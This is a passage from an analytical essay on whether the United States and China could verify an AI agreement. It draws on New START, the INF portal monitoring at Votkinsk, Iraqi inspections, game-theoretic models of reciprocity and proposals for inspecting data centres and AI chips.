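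In 1985 Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod examined when retaliation can sustain a bargain. Axelrod was known for his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod and Keohane argued that states can do something similar if they expect to keep dealing with each other, care about the future, and can observe each other's moves reliably and quickly. It also helps if the stakes stay fairly regular from one round to the next and if there are few players, since in a larger group each would rather leave the punishing to others.

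A small invented example shows how these conditions interact. In each round a state gets 3 if both sides keep the deal, 5 if it cheats while the other complies, and 1 once the deal has collapsed. Let δ again measure how much the next round matters compared with this one, and suppose the victim discovers the cheating after n rounds and then ends the deal for good. A cheat collects 5 for n rounds and 1 ever after, while a faithful partner collects 3 throughout. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

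δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If δ is 0.9, the deal survives only if the victim finds out within six rounds. If δ is 0.97, the victim can take up to 22 rounds. So governments that care more about the future can sustain the deal with slower detection.

Copying the other side's last move works badly when someone misreads a move. If one state mistakes an innocent act for cheating and retaliates, its partner retaliates in turn, and the two can continue this way indefinitely. Axelrod's remedy was to retaliate slightly less harshly than the other side did, so that the conflict dies down.

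### Paying in parts and paying in restraint

ITER's members pay for the reactor mostly with components. They agreed on the value of each component in advance, in a special accounting unit. If a magnet costs its maker twice as much as expected, the maker pays the difference and gets no extra credit. The members also wanted experience making the parts, so they divided up jobs that one factory could have done more cheaply. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Each member gets access to all the scientific results whatever its share of the construction, which for some is about 9%.

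The space station's partners agreed to minimize payments and barter where they could. The American shuttle carried Europe's laboratory, Columbus, into orbit, and in return Europe supplied two connecting modules for the American part of the station. Europe later covered some of its share of the running costs by building the section that powers and propels Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon.

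Members of these projects also track where the money is spent. The European Space Agency places contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays in. CERN has a milder rule that sometimes lets a firm from a country with too few contracts match a lower bid from elsewhere. These rules raise costs and draw complaints from engineers, but they give each government something to show its taxpayers.

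If a partner in big science stops contributing, the others keep what it has already delivered. Europe's Columbus laboratory would stay in orbit even if Europe left the International Space Station programme. The partner that stops also hurts itself. In an arms treaty, the partners exchange restraint and access, which don't accumulate in the same way. A government that has held back for ten years can start building weapons tomorrow, and may even gain by it. Last year's inspection is little evidence of what that government is doing this year. Arms control therefore needs a credible threat of retaliation much more than big science does.

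### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, came close to pure specific reciprocity. It took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers each, including those not in use. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. They exchanged databases of their forces twice a year, and in between they notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number, so inspectors could check the weapons they saw against the other government's declarations.

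The exchange was even. In 2011 each country carried out all 18 of its inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 the two had completed 328 inspections, 42 data exchanges and 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Inspections had stopped in March 2020, after about nine years. At a combined limit of 36 a year, nine years allows 324 inspections, so both sides must have used nearly all of their allowance.

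The inspections stopped by agreement because of the pandemic. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded within a day by exempting all its facilities. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States, so only one side could inspect. The United States answered that the visas and air routes were available. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the commission meant to settle such disputes, then refused to set a new date.

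The State Department declared Russia in violation of New START in January 2023. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it was not withdrawing. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in steps, which the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States would uphold "the principle of reciprocity". The table shows what each side gave up.

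| What the two sides exchanged | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas by June 2023 |
| Databases | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023, but published totals in May |
| Notifications about missiles and launchers | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Data from missile test flights | Would not meet to arrange the exchange | Withheld from June 2023 |
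| Notice of missile launches, under a separate agreement | Said it would continue | Continued |
| Limits on weapons | Said it would keep them | Kept them |

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the Americans wanted a better treaty that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would keep to the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

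Six months later there was no dialogue between the two governments, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, Lotz (2026) called the meeting striking but without immediate concrete results. The leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

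The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the meeting could be a starting point but gave no grounds for expecting negotiations soon (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that these three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate, which would be reciprocal restraint without a treaty.

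### Why the retaliation did not work

The American countermeasures did not bring Russia back. On 2 June 2023 an American official said that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. One reason is that Washington was withdrawing benefits Russia had already given up. When the Americans cancelled Russian inspectors' visas, Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020, more than three years earlier, according to the State Department.

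The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* notes that Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist in Washington, thought Moscow had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to stop American support for Ukraine. If Williams is right, matching Russia's cuts in inspections and missile reporting was never going to be enough, because Russia also wanted a change in American policy on the war.

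Retaliation worked better in an older case because it threatened something Moscow still wanted. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty. Washington said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviets fixed the problem, and in 1989 they agreed to dismantle the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, so the threat of losing a future agreement mattered much more to him than it would have to Putin in 2023.

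Perkovich also says in *No Losers*, a paper on the future of arms control, that the value of a bargain can change after the parties sign it. If the military balance shifts and the old limits come to favour one side, the other has a reason to cheat or leave. In his account, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has withdrawn from them, including the ABM Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran, even though the other side was complying in both cases. He adds that many countries now doubt that they can trust the United States. Retaliation cannot help much with that problem, since Iran's compliance did not keep the United States in the deal.

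The New START dispute also resembled a feud in some ways, as each government said it was responding to the other. Russia said it stopped inspections because its own inspectors could not travel, and the United States said it withheld data because Russia had. Within ten months of Russia's first refusal, nearly all information exchange under the treaty had stopped.

But the unravelling went no further while the treaty lasted. The Americans never responded to a refused inspection by adding warheads, which would have been a much more severe step, and they said in advance that they would reverse each of their measures if Russia complied. Axelrod recommended roughly this approach. *The End of New START*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, notes that the United States had not detected Russia breaking out of the limits. For three years running, however,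 the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the limit on warheads, because satellites cannot count them.

This is a discouraging precedent for a joint AI verifier. Both governments found it much easier to give up access than restraint, because ending inspections does not weaken an army or start an arms race. For the same reason, a state that wanted to protest about Taiwan or tariffs could switch off the verifier. If the treaty let the other state respond only by switching off its own half, the protester might not care.

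### Upheaval as an opening

Vaynman (2026) argues in the book *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval often makes states more likely to sign arms control agreements. Upheaval might be expected to have the opposite effect, because the threat of retaliation depends on future dealings and a new leader may abandon the agreement.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad count includes demilitarised zones, bans on whole classes of weapons, and treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as Versailles. In earlier work with Coe, she asked why such agreements are so rare. In the book, she returns to that question and also asks why some agreements have intrusive inspections while others have almost none.

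Her answer starts from what each state believes about the other. If two states already expect each other to cooperate, they can rely on an informal understanding and avoid the burden of monitoring. If each is sure the other would cheat, they sign no agreement. A change of leader or a wave of public unrest in one state makes the other less sure of what it believed. States that had been cooperating then hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. States that had expected cheating may risk an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring.

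The invented figures below show how this can happen. A deal that the other side keeps is worth 10 to a state, and no deal is worth 0. If the other side cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring. Monitoring reveals cheating sooner, so the loss falls to 7 with light monitoring and 3 with heavy monitoring. The money spent and secrets exposed through monitoring subtract 0.5 if it is light and 2 if it is heavy.

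| Chance that the other side would cheat | Informal understanding | Lightly monitored agreement | Heavily monitored agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | −8.0 | −5.8 | −3.7 |

A state that starts to doubt a partner it trusted moves from the first row to the second, and prefers a lightly monitored agreement to the old understanding. A state that is 90% sure its partner will cheat does best with no deal. If a new government on the other side lowers that to 50%, a heavily monitored agreement becomes worth having.

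Vaynman's dissertation of the same title (2014) tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences on arms control, she found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. Her main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which American officials negotiated while arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere.

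That example fits both Vaynman's explanation and Jervis's, which is that the Soviet Union really was becoming more liberal. Vaynman makes the bolder claim that the possibility of change is enough, even if nobody yet knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the last. The statistical results are better evidence for this than the Gorbachev example, because a large set of upheavals must include many that brought in a worse leader.

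Signing an agreement is also easier than keeping it. The American withdrawals Perkovich lists came after changes of president. A change of government may persuade a rival to risk signing a treaty, and the next change may end it, so states that sign during an upheaval have particular reason to want the benefits early.

Xi has led China since 2012, so Washington has had little reason to revise its view of what Beijing would do. Chinese officials face an American government that can change course every four years. If Vaynman is right, that might make them readier to take a chance on a deal, but they should also want heavy monitoring, which China has usually resisted.

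### What the United States and China could match

Parts of New START have fairly close equivalents in AI. Each government could declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, as the superpowers declared missiles. Inspectors could visit a few data centres at short notice to check the chips against the declaration. Incident reports, which the two governments have already discussed, would serve roughly the same purpose as New START's notifications.

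New START could set equal numbers because the two arsenals were about the same size. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so equality would be hard to define. Suppose, for illustration, that America has 100 large data centres and China has 20. If each side may inspect ten a year, American inspectors see half of China's sites and Chinese inspectors see a tenth of America's. If each may inspect a tenth of the other's sites, the Chinese get ten visits and the Americans get two. Beijing could reasonably call the first arrangement unfair, and Washington would object to the second for the same reason.

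The United States is also more open than China. Much of what a Chinese inspector would want to know about the location of American data centres is already in company announcements, planning documents and local newspapers. Less of the corresponding Chinese information is public, so Washington would learn more than Beijing from a mutual declaration. China would also have reason to hesitate over counting chips, because some of its companies have obtained advanced chips that American law forbids anyone to sell them, and an honest declaration would help American officials find the smugglers.

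The position is probably reversed inside the buildings. If American models are ahead, Beijing would learn more from inspecting how an American laboratory trains them than Washington would from an equally thorough inspection in China. That suggests trading unlike things, such as more Chinese openness about sites in return for access to chips or something else Beijing values. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, recommends that the United States seriously explore arms deals with asymmetric terms, and Schelling made a similar case for package deals in 1960. Governments can agree on values for very different contributions, as they did for ITER. But ITER's members can examine a magnet before they credit the member that made it, whereas a state can't show a rival how valuable a secret is without revealing some of it.

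Incident reports look like the easiest thing to exchange, but they would be of little use alone. The State Department says that most New START notifications were meant to help each side check the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections". If China reports no serious AI incidents in a year, the United States can't tell whether there were none, a company hid one from the authorities, or the authorities chose not to report one. China would have the same trouble if the United States reported none, so in Axelrod and Keohane's terms, neither side could see the other's move.

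The exchange would also need a penalty that hurts more than the loss of inspections. One option might be to cut off computing power that American companies rent to Chinese customers, which the owner can do on the day a violation comes to light. Chips that China has already bought are much less useful for this, since nobody can take them back. However, Washington can threaten to end the rentals only if it first allows them, and American policy has been moving the other way.

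### When one breakout is enough

Reciprocity depends on the victim still being able to retaliate after it discovers the cheating. Sceptics doubt this would hold for AI, where a secret project might succeed before a rival could react. That possibility is also a problem for Coe and Vaynman's model, but it is especially damaging to reciprocity.

In the first example, complying is worth 3 a round. Suppose a state makes one secret attempt to win. If its rival catches it in time, the deal collapses and the cheater gets 1 in every later round. Otherwise, the cheater wins for good and gets 5 a round. Ignoring what it earns while the work is under way, cheating is worth 5(1 − c) + c a round on average, where c is the chance of being caught. Complying is better only if c is at least 50%. If winning is worth 20 a round, c has to be at least 17/19, or about 89%. These thresholds don't depend on δ, the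 value of the future. In an ordinary repeated game, a government that cares more about the future is more afraid of retaliation. Here the winner enjoys that future too, so caring more about it doesn't make a government more likely to comply.

The usual answer is to divide a large bargain into small steps. Axelrod gave the example of Henry Kissinger, who arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages after the 1973 war. Each stage was tied to a step by Egypt, so neither side had to risk everything on one move by the other. The United States and China could begin by declaring a few data centres and widen the exchange only while both complied. Small steps limit what either country loses by making an honest first move, but they don't address a secret project outside the declared sites, which could be decisive at any stage.

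A state could also protect itself by staying ready to resume development. If its own researchers and chips could catch up within a few months of discovering a breach, a cheating rival would have only a few months to win. The thousands of warheads that their treaties let the superpowers keep gave them similar protection. But an AI laboratory that can catch up quickly after a rival cheats can also get ahead quickly by cheating.

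## Inspection that checks compliance without exposing secrets

A state can retaliate only against cheating it detects, and detecting a forbidden AI project will probably require looking inside data centres. But inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets the inspector can exploit. Coe and Vaynman think this transparency–security trade-off is a better explanation than distrust for why arms control is rare. A state that distrusts its rival can always ask to inspect, but distrust alone doesn't explain why the rival so often refuses.

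### How much a state can show

In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. Without inspectors, A has to catch a certain share of B's attempts by its own means, which was 33% in the earlier invented example. Suppose A's spies and satellites catch only 20%. B must then open up if it wants a deal, and the question is how far.

B has to open up enough to make cheating a bad bet. That is the lower limit. There is also an upper limit, because inspectors who have walked through B's bases can tell A's generals where to aim. A may come to prefer an attack, or an arms race it now knows how to win, to keeping the deal. B can see this coming, and it can throw the inspectors out and arm as fast as possible. The deal survives only if there is enough value to give A what it could get by exploiting its knowledge and B what it could get by expelling the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's condition,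 with simpler symbols, is

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is what A can expect from a conflict with B after B has opened itself to inspection, and the right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide. As before, δ discounts the future, k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, W is what B can expect once armed, and V is what B can expect if the deal collapses.

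With the earlier numbers, 1 + 0.99E − 1 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10) cannot exceed 100, so E can be at most about 86. Without any inspection, A could expect 80 from a conflict with B. Inspections can therefore raise what A expects from a conflict by about 6 before the deal fails.

How much detection this makes possible depends on what A learns in the process. The left column of the table shows how much each extra ten percentage points of detection improves A's prospects in a conflict. B's prospects worsen by the same amount.

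| Gain to A from each extra ten points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | 37% | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 44% | 35% | No |

The minimum detection rate A needs also rises down the table, because an A that could profit from attacking wants a larger share for holding back, which leaves less to reward B. In the last row, inspection that catches 35% of attempts is too weak to deter B, inspection that catches 44% is too dangerous for B to permit, and every level in between is both too weak and too dangerous.

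Now suppose the inspectors learn only whether B is arming. The upper limit disappears, so a deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A knows at once if B cheats, and responds as quickly or slowly as it would if B armed without a deal. Signing therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and both sides save the expense of arming and responding to it. This holds even for a decisive weapon. The monitoring doesn't have to be perfect either, since B would also rather keep the deal than lose it. The proof relies on the earlier assumption that a single attempt has little chance of succeeding before A can react.

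This counts against the claim that high stakes alone rule out cooperation. In the model, a bigger gain from cheating raises the lower limit, but a deal fails only if exposure has set an upper limit beneath it. A sceptic can reply that with AI, the gain from cheating and the danger of exposure grow together. Someone who steals a missile design still has to build a factory, but someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it the same day. So the more powerful the AI model, the more an inspector could steal. I think this is the strongest sceptical argument, but it depends on secrets being exposed, and engineers can reduce how much an inspection reveals.

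Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a third party that has full access but reports only whether the state is complying. A joint AI verifier would be an automated version of this third party. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect the third party of bias or fear that its enemy has infiltrated it.

### Iraq and the empty cupboard

Iraq had grounds for that fear. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which American intelligence could not do from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Given that record, only very intrusive inspection would have been convincing.

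Meanwhile the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its officers about the weapons could also learn how to reach him.

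Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at sites like these. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and established that it had no such weapons. To Coe and Vaynman, this suggests that inspectors with full access could have established the same thing without a war.

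Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to keep fearing weapons he no longer had. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, say that no evidence supports this and that recordings of Saddam's meetings suggest he was worried about his regime's safety. The Americans had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq did plan to restart its weapons programs once sanctions ended. The inspections were also one-sided, and few governments have had as much to fear from inspectors as Saddam's did. Iraq is therefore too extreme a case to be a good model for relations between Washington and Beijing.

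Iraq's case does show that an innocent state may refuse to be searched, so designers of an AI treaty need to allow for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, suggests that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule stops a state that is cheating from using secrecy as an excuse to block inspections. It would also have condemned Iraq in the years when it was hiding no violations and wanted only to keep inspectors out of its president's private rooms.

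Britain's secret between the world wars was its military weakness. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so limits on them could be checked without inspectors, but limits on armies and air forces could not. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could probably have monitored these forces, because Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and both the British and the French thought the supervision worked.

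Britain would not accept the same treatment at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried mainly about the effect on France, a friend that Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend against a German attack. An inspection would have shown that the promise was worth little. American officials similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would see how thinly the Philippines were defended.

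A government would have the same reason to refuse inspection if its best AI laboratory was further behind than it admitted, or if its data centres were easy to break into. A verifier that returned only a yes or no on treaty compliance would suit such a government.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could also have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspectors, but no economy could have withstood such a ban. A ban on all large-scale AI training would be easier to check than a ban on dangerous training for the same reason, but it would do the same kind of economic damage.

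### A gate in Votkinsk and a gate in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most encouraging case, because the same two governments failed to agree on inspections and then succeeded. The missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspection of any site connected with missiles. Moscow refused because it believed the inspectors would come to study Soviet weapons. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American plants, including stealth technology and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

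The idea later embarrassed the Americans, who had proposed it. In March 1987 they again proposed inspection at "any time and place" and were surprised when the Soviets accepted, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research archive in Washington. An American negotiator said in an oral history from ADST (2016), an association that interviews retired diplomats, that the Soviets had begun to take positions "seemingly more open than ours". He doubted that they would have carried out all of them.

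To check missile production, the treaty only let each side watch one factory gate in the other's country. The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the inspections, describes how the Americans told them apart. Inspectors could not enter the plant, but when a railcar big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 came out, they could weigh it, measure it and make an image of the missile inside its canister. They could identify the missile by its second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also pick a canister and have the cap opened.

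Accounts seem to differ on who deserves credit for the sensors. The official history says Soviet negotiators proposed them, while Coe and Vaynman say the Americans devised them.

The Soviets also got a gate, at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. The plant no longer made anything that resembled a banned missile, and the Americans accepted the inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. According to FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defence plant where Soviet personnel ever carried out continuous inspection. Under the treaty, both sides would lose the right to monitor these gates if the Soviets went a year without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones.

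CargoScan, the machine that made the images, arrived late. It was complicated, and the two sides took a long time to agree on how to use it. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace, although the other inspections were going well. Supporters of an AI treaty can expect opponents to exploit delays in the same way if they sign it before the verification instrument is finished.

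Coe and Vaynman treat the two rounds almost as an experiment, in which the missiles stayed the same and the method of inspection changed. But the Soviet leadership changed too, and Jervis would give most of the credit to Gorbachev. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this objection with Politburo records and memoirs, which show that Soviet leaders came to think their generals had been resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence. Revealing these would be embarrassing but would not help an attacker. The leaders had therefore changed their minds about how much harm inspection would do, although it may have taken a leader like Gorbachev to ask the question. The American side offers a cleaner comparison, because Ronald Reagan was president for nearly all of both rounds, and his government rejected one form of inspection and accepted another.

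The gate at Votkinsk is also a counterexample to the best objection from the big-science cases, that partners in a laboratory can keep their secrets while a state under inspection cannot. The Soviet Union withheld almost everything about the factory, but the treaty worked because the only fact that mattered was the size of what came out, which inspectors could see from the road.

### Where AI falls

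Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientists who coined the term "dead zone", think AI has nothing like a gate. *Dual Use Deception* (2023) observes that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states have nonetheless limited a good deal of it. It uses two properties to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else the inspectors will see.

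They then sorted all 24 technologies that modern states have armed themselves with. Some changed category over time, so there were 29 cases.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of checks. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspectors. |
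| **Military use is hard to recognise** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States sometimes agreed, usually on narrow limits, and accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants. | 5 cases, such as drones, cyber weapons and space technology after 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

The only agreement in the bottom right corner, which is the dead zone, is the Biological Weapons Convention with its missing inspectors.

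Nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so checking compliance requires inspection, but an inspection exposes little else. In 1967, officials in Bonn worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants, but did not mention any wider military danger.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to verify. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell which ones were for research. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to wreck it. Moscow wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. They also refused to let Soviet inspectors near their other space systems, and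 three sets of talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone on both counts, because any sign that a system is military is likely to lie deep in its code and the same algorithms will be used throughout the economy and the armed forces. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

This looks right for AI in weapons, but I think they claim too much about AI in general. AI is not among their 29 cases and would hardly qualify under their own rules, which exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons or serve as components. They explain that states have had little reason to limit most of those technologies, so the absence of treaties about them would prove little. They also hold inspection tools fixed to isolate the effect of the technology, which is sensible for their purpose but means we can't learn from their result what better tools would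 do.

A treaty can also avoid having to distinguish military from peaceful uses. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covers both kinds of nuclear explosion, so nobody has to determine the purpose of an explosion in the atmosphere. A rule that every training run above a certain size must pass a safety test would likewise apply to both a hospital's model and an army's. Inspectors would still have to tell large training runs from other computing, which is hard, but they could ignore what the models were for.

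Governments could leave fewer secrets within an inspector's reach by keeping large AI data centres away from military sites, as Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). This would not protect the models themselves, which are the secrets an AI company cares about most.

### Six ways to look inside a data centre

Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' job into four questions. Did a state's declared models come from the computing it declared? Do those models, and the data and code behind them, comply with the rules? Are known data centres being used for undeclared work? Has anyone hidden a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips? They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to answer all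 four questions, so a cheat would have to defeat all six layers.

The table lists them. The third column is partly a judgement about what could go wrong.

| Layer | What it would measure | What it could expose | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What code and data each chip has processed | Potentially everything on the chip, if the feature has a flaw or a hidden back door | Basic versions are on sale, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
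| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Models and data, unless a sealed computer does the comparing | Designs and early pilots |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar signals, as a check on how much work the chips did | Little from the signal itself, but more if inspectors re-run the work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | Whatever employees decide to tell | Ready to start |
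| Interviews with staff | The same, and whether people's stories agree | Anything the staff know, and which of them a spy might recruit | Ready to start |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and hackers can find | Nothing the host has agreed to show | In use |

Governments could use the last three layers immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how loyal employees are and how well they lie. Interviews, the layer most like inspection in Iraq, could also expose secrets, because an engineer who knows whether the laboratory broke the rules knows a great deal more. The three technical layers could expose less, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research has made substantial progress.

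Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about starting soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. They argue that increased access, such as physical inspection, "can often substitute" for missing technology. This is a reasonable plan for locating chips. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras and check that none leave. The host would reveal how many chips it had and where, which would help a saboteur but not someone trying to copy a model.

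Hosts want to limit inspectors' access to what the chips are doing. Granting more access to make up for a missing device would improve detection but also expose more secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest a better approach. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very narrow one to the outside. The chips in a group could still be used to answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but the narrow connection would make it impractical to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the computations. The operator would lose some flexibility, because the same chips could no longer be used for large training runs that the treaty allowed.

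Their timescales depend on how much new hardware a method needs. In November 2024 they wrote that secure location reporting built into chips was at least two years away. A separate secure processor, fitted beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof case, might take one or two years to develop and another year to install widely. The first of those periods has now passed. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and still listed chip security strong enough for treaties among those that need research. Physical inspection and power monitoring were available, but the mechanisms it describes as most necessary for treaties were not. These are meters on the chip, proof that a training run happened as described, and remote off-switches.

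Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that states could spread training over many small sites, that better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed, and that a treaty might have to cover even the AI used by militaries and intelligence agencies. They asked what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
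|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The first row describes big science. Partners in a joint institution can see what happens to what they pool, so the Oxford group thinks states could check such a project now. The third row, which is closer to arms control, is the one that matters for a joint verifier.

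The group sees two ways to check data centres. In both, while a data centre runs, its hardware produces a cryptographic commitment to everything it processes, a short string of characters that fixes the data without revealing them. The operator later takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, test them against the rules and release only the result. One method gets the commitments from security features already in leading chips, and the other gets them from new equipment on the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install this off-chip equipment in perhaps as little as several months. They think new features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and that outsiders cannot fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

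Several months is an optimistic estimate for equipment that has to withstand a great power's intelligence services, and the group admits that many questions about cost and scale remain open. Its five-year estimate is more plausible. Both estimates apply only if governments have decided to try.

Many technical studies cover only the lower of the two limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly analyses only technical feasibility, not commercial or sovereignty frictions. It is fair to leave those to other studies, but a method can pass a technical analysis and still be unacceptable to every government.

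### Prototypes and tests

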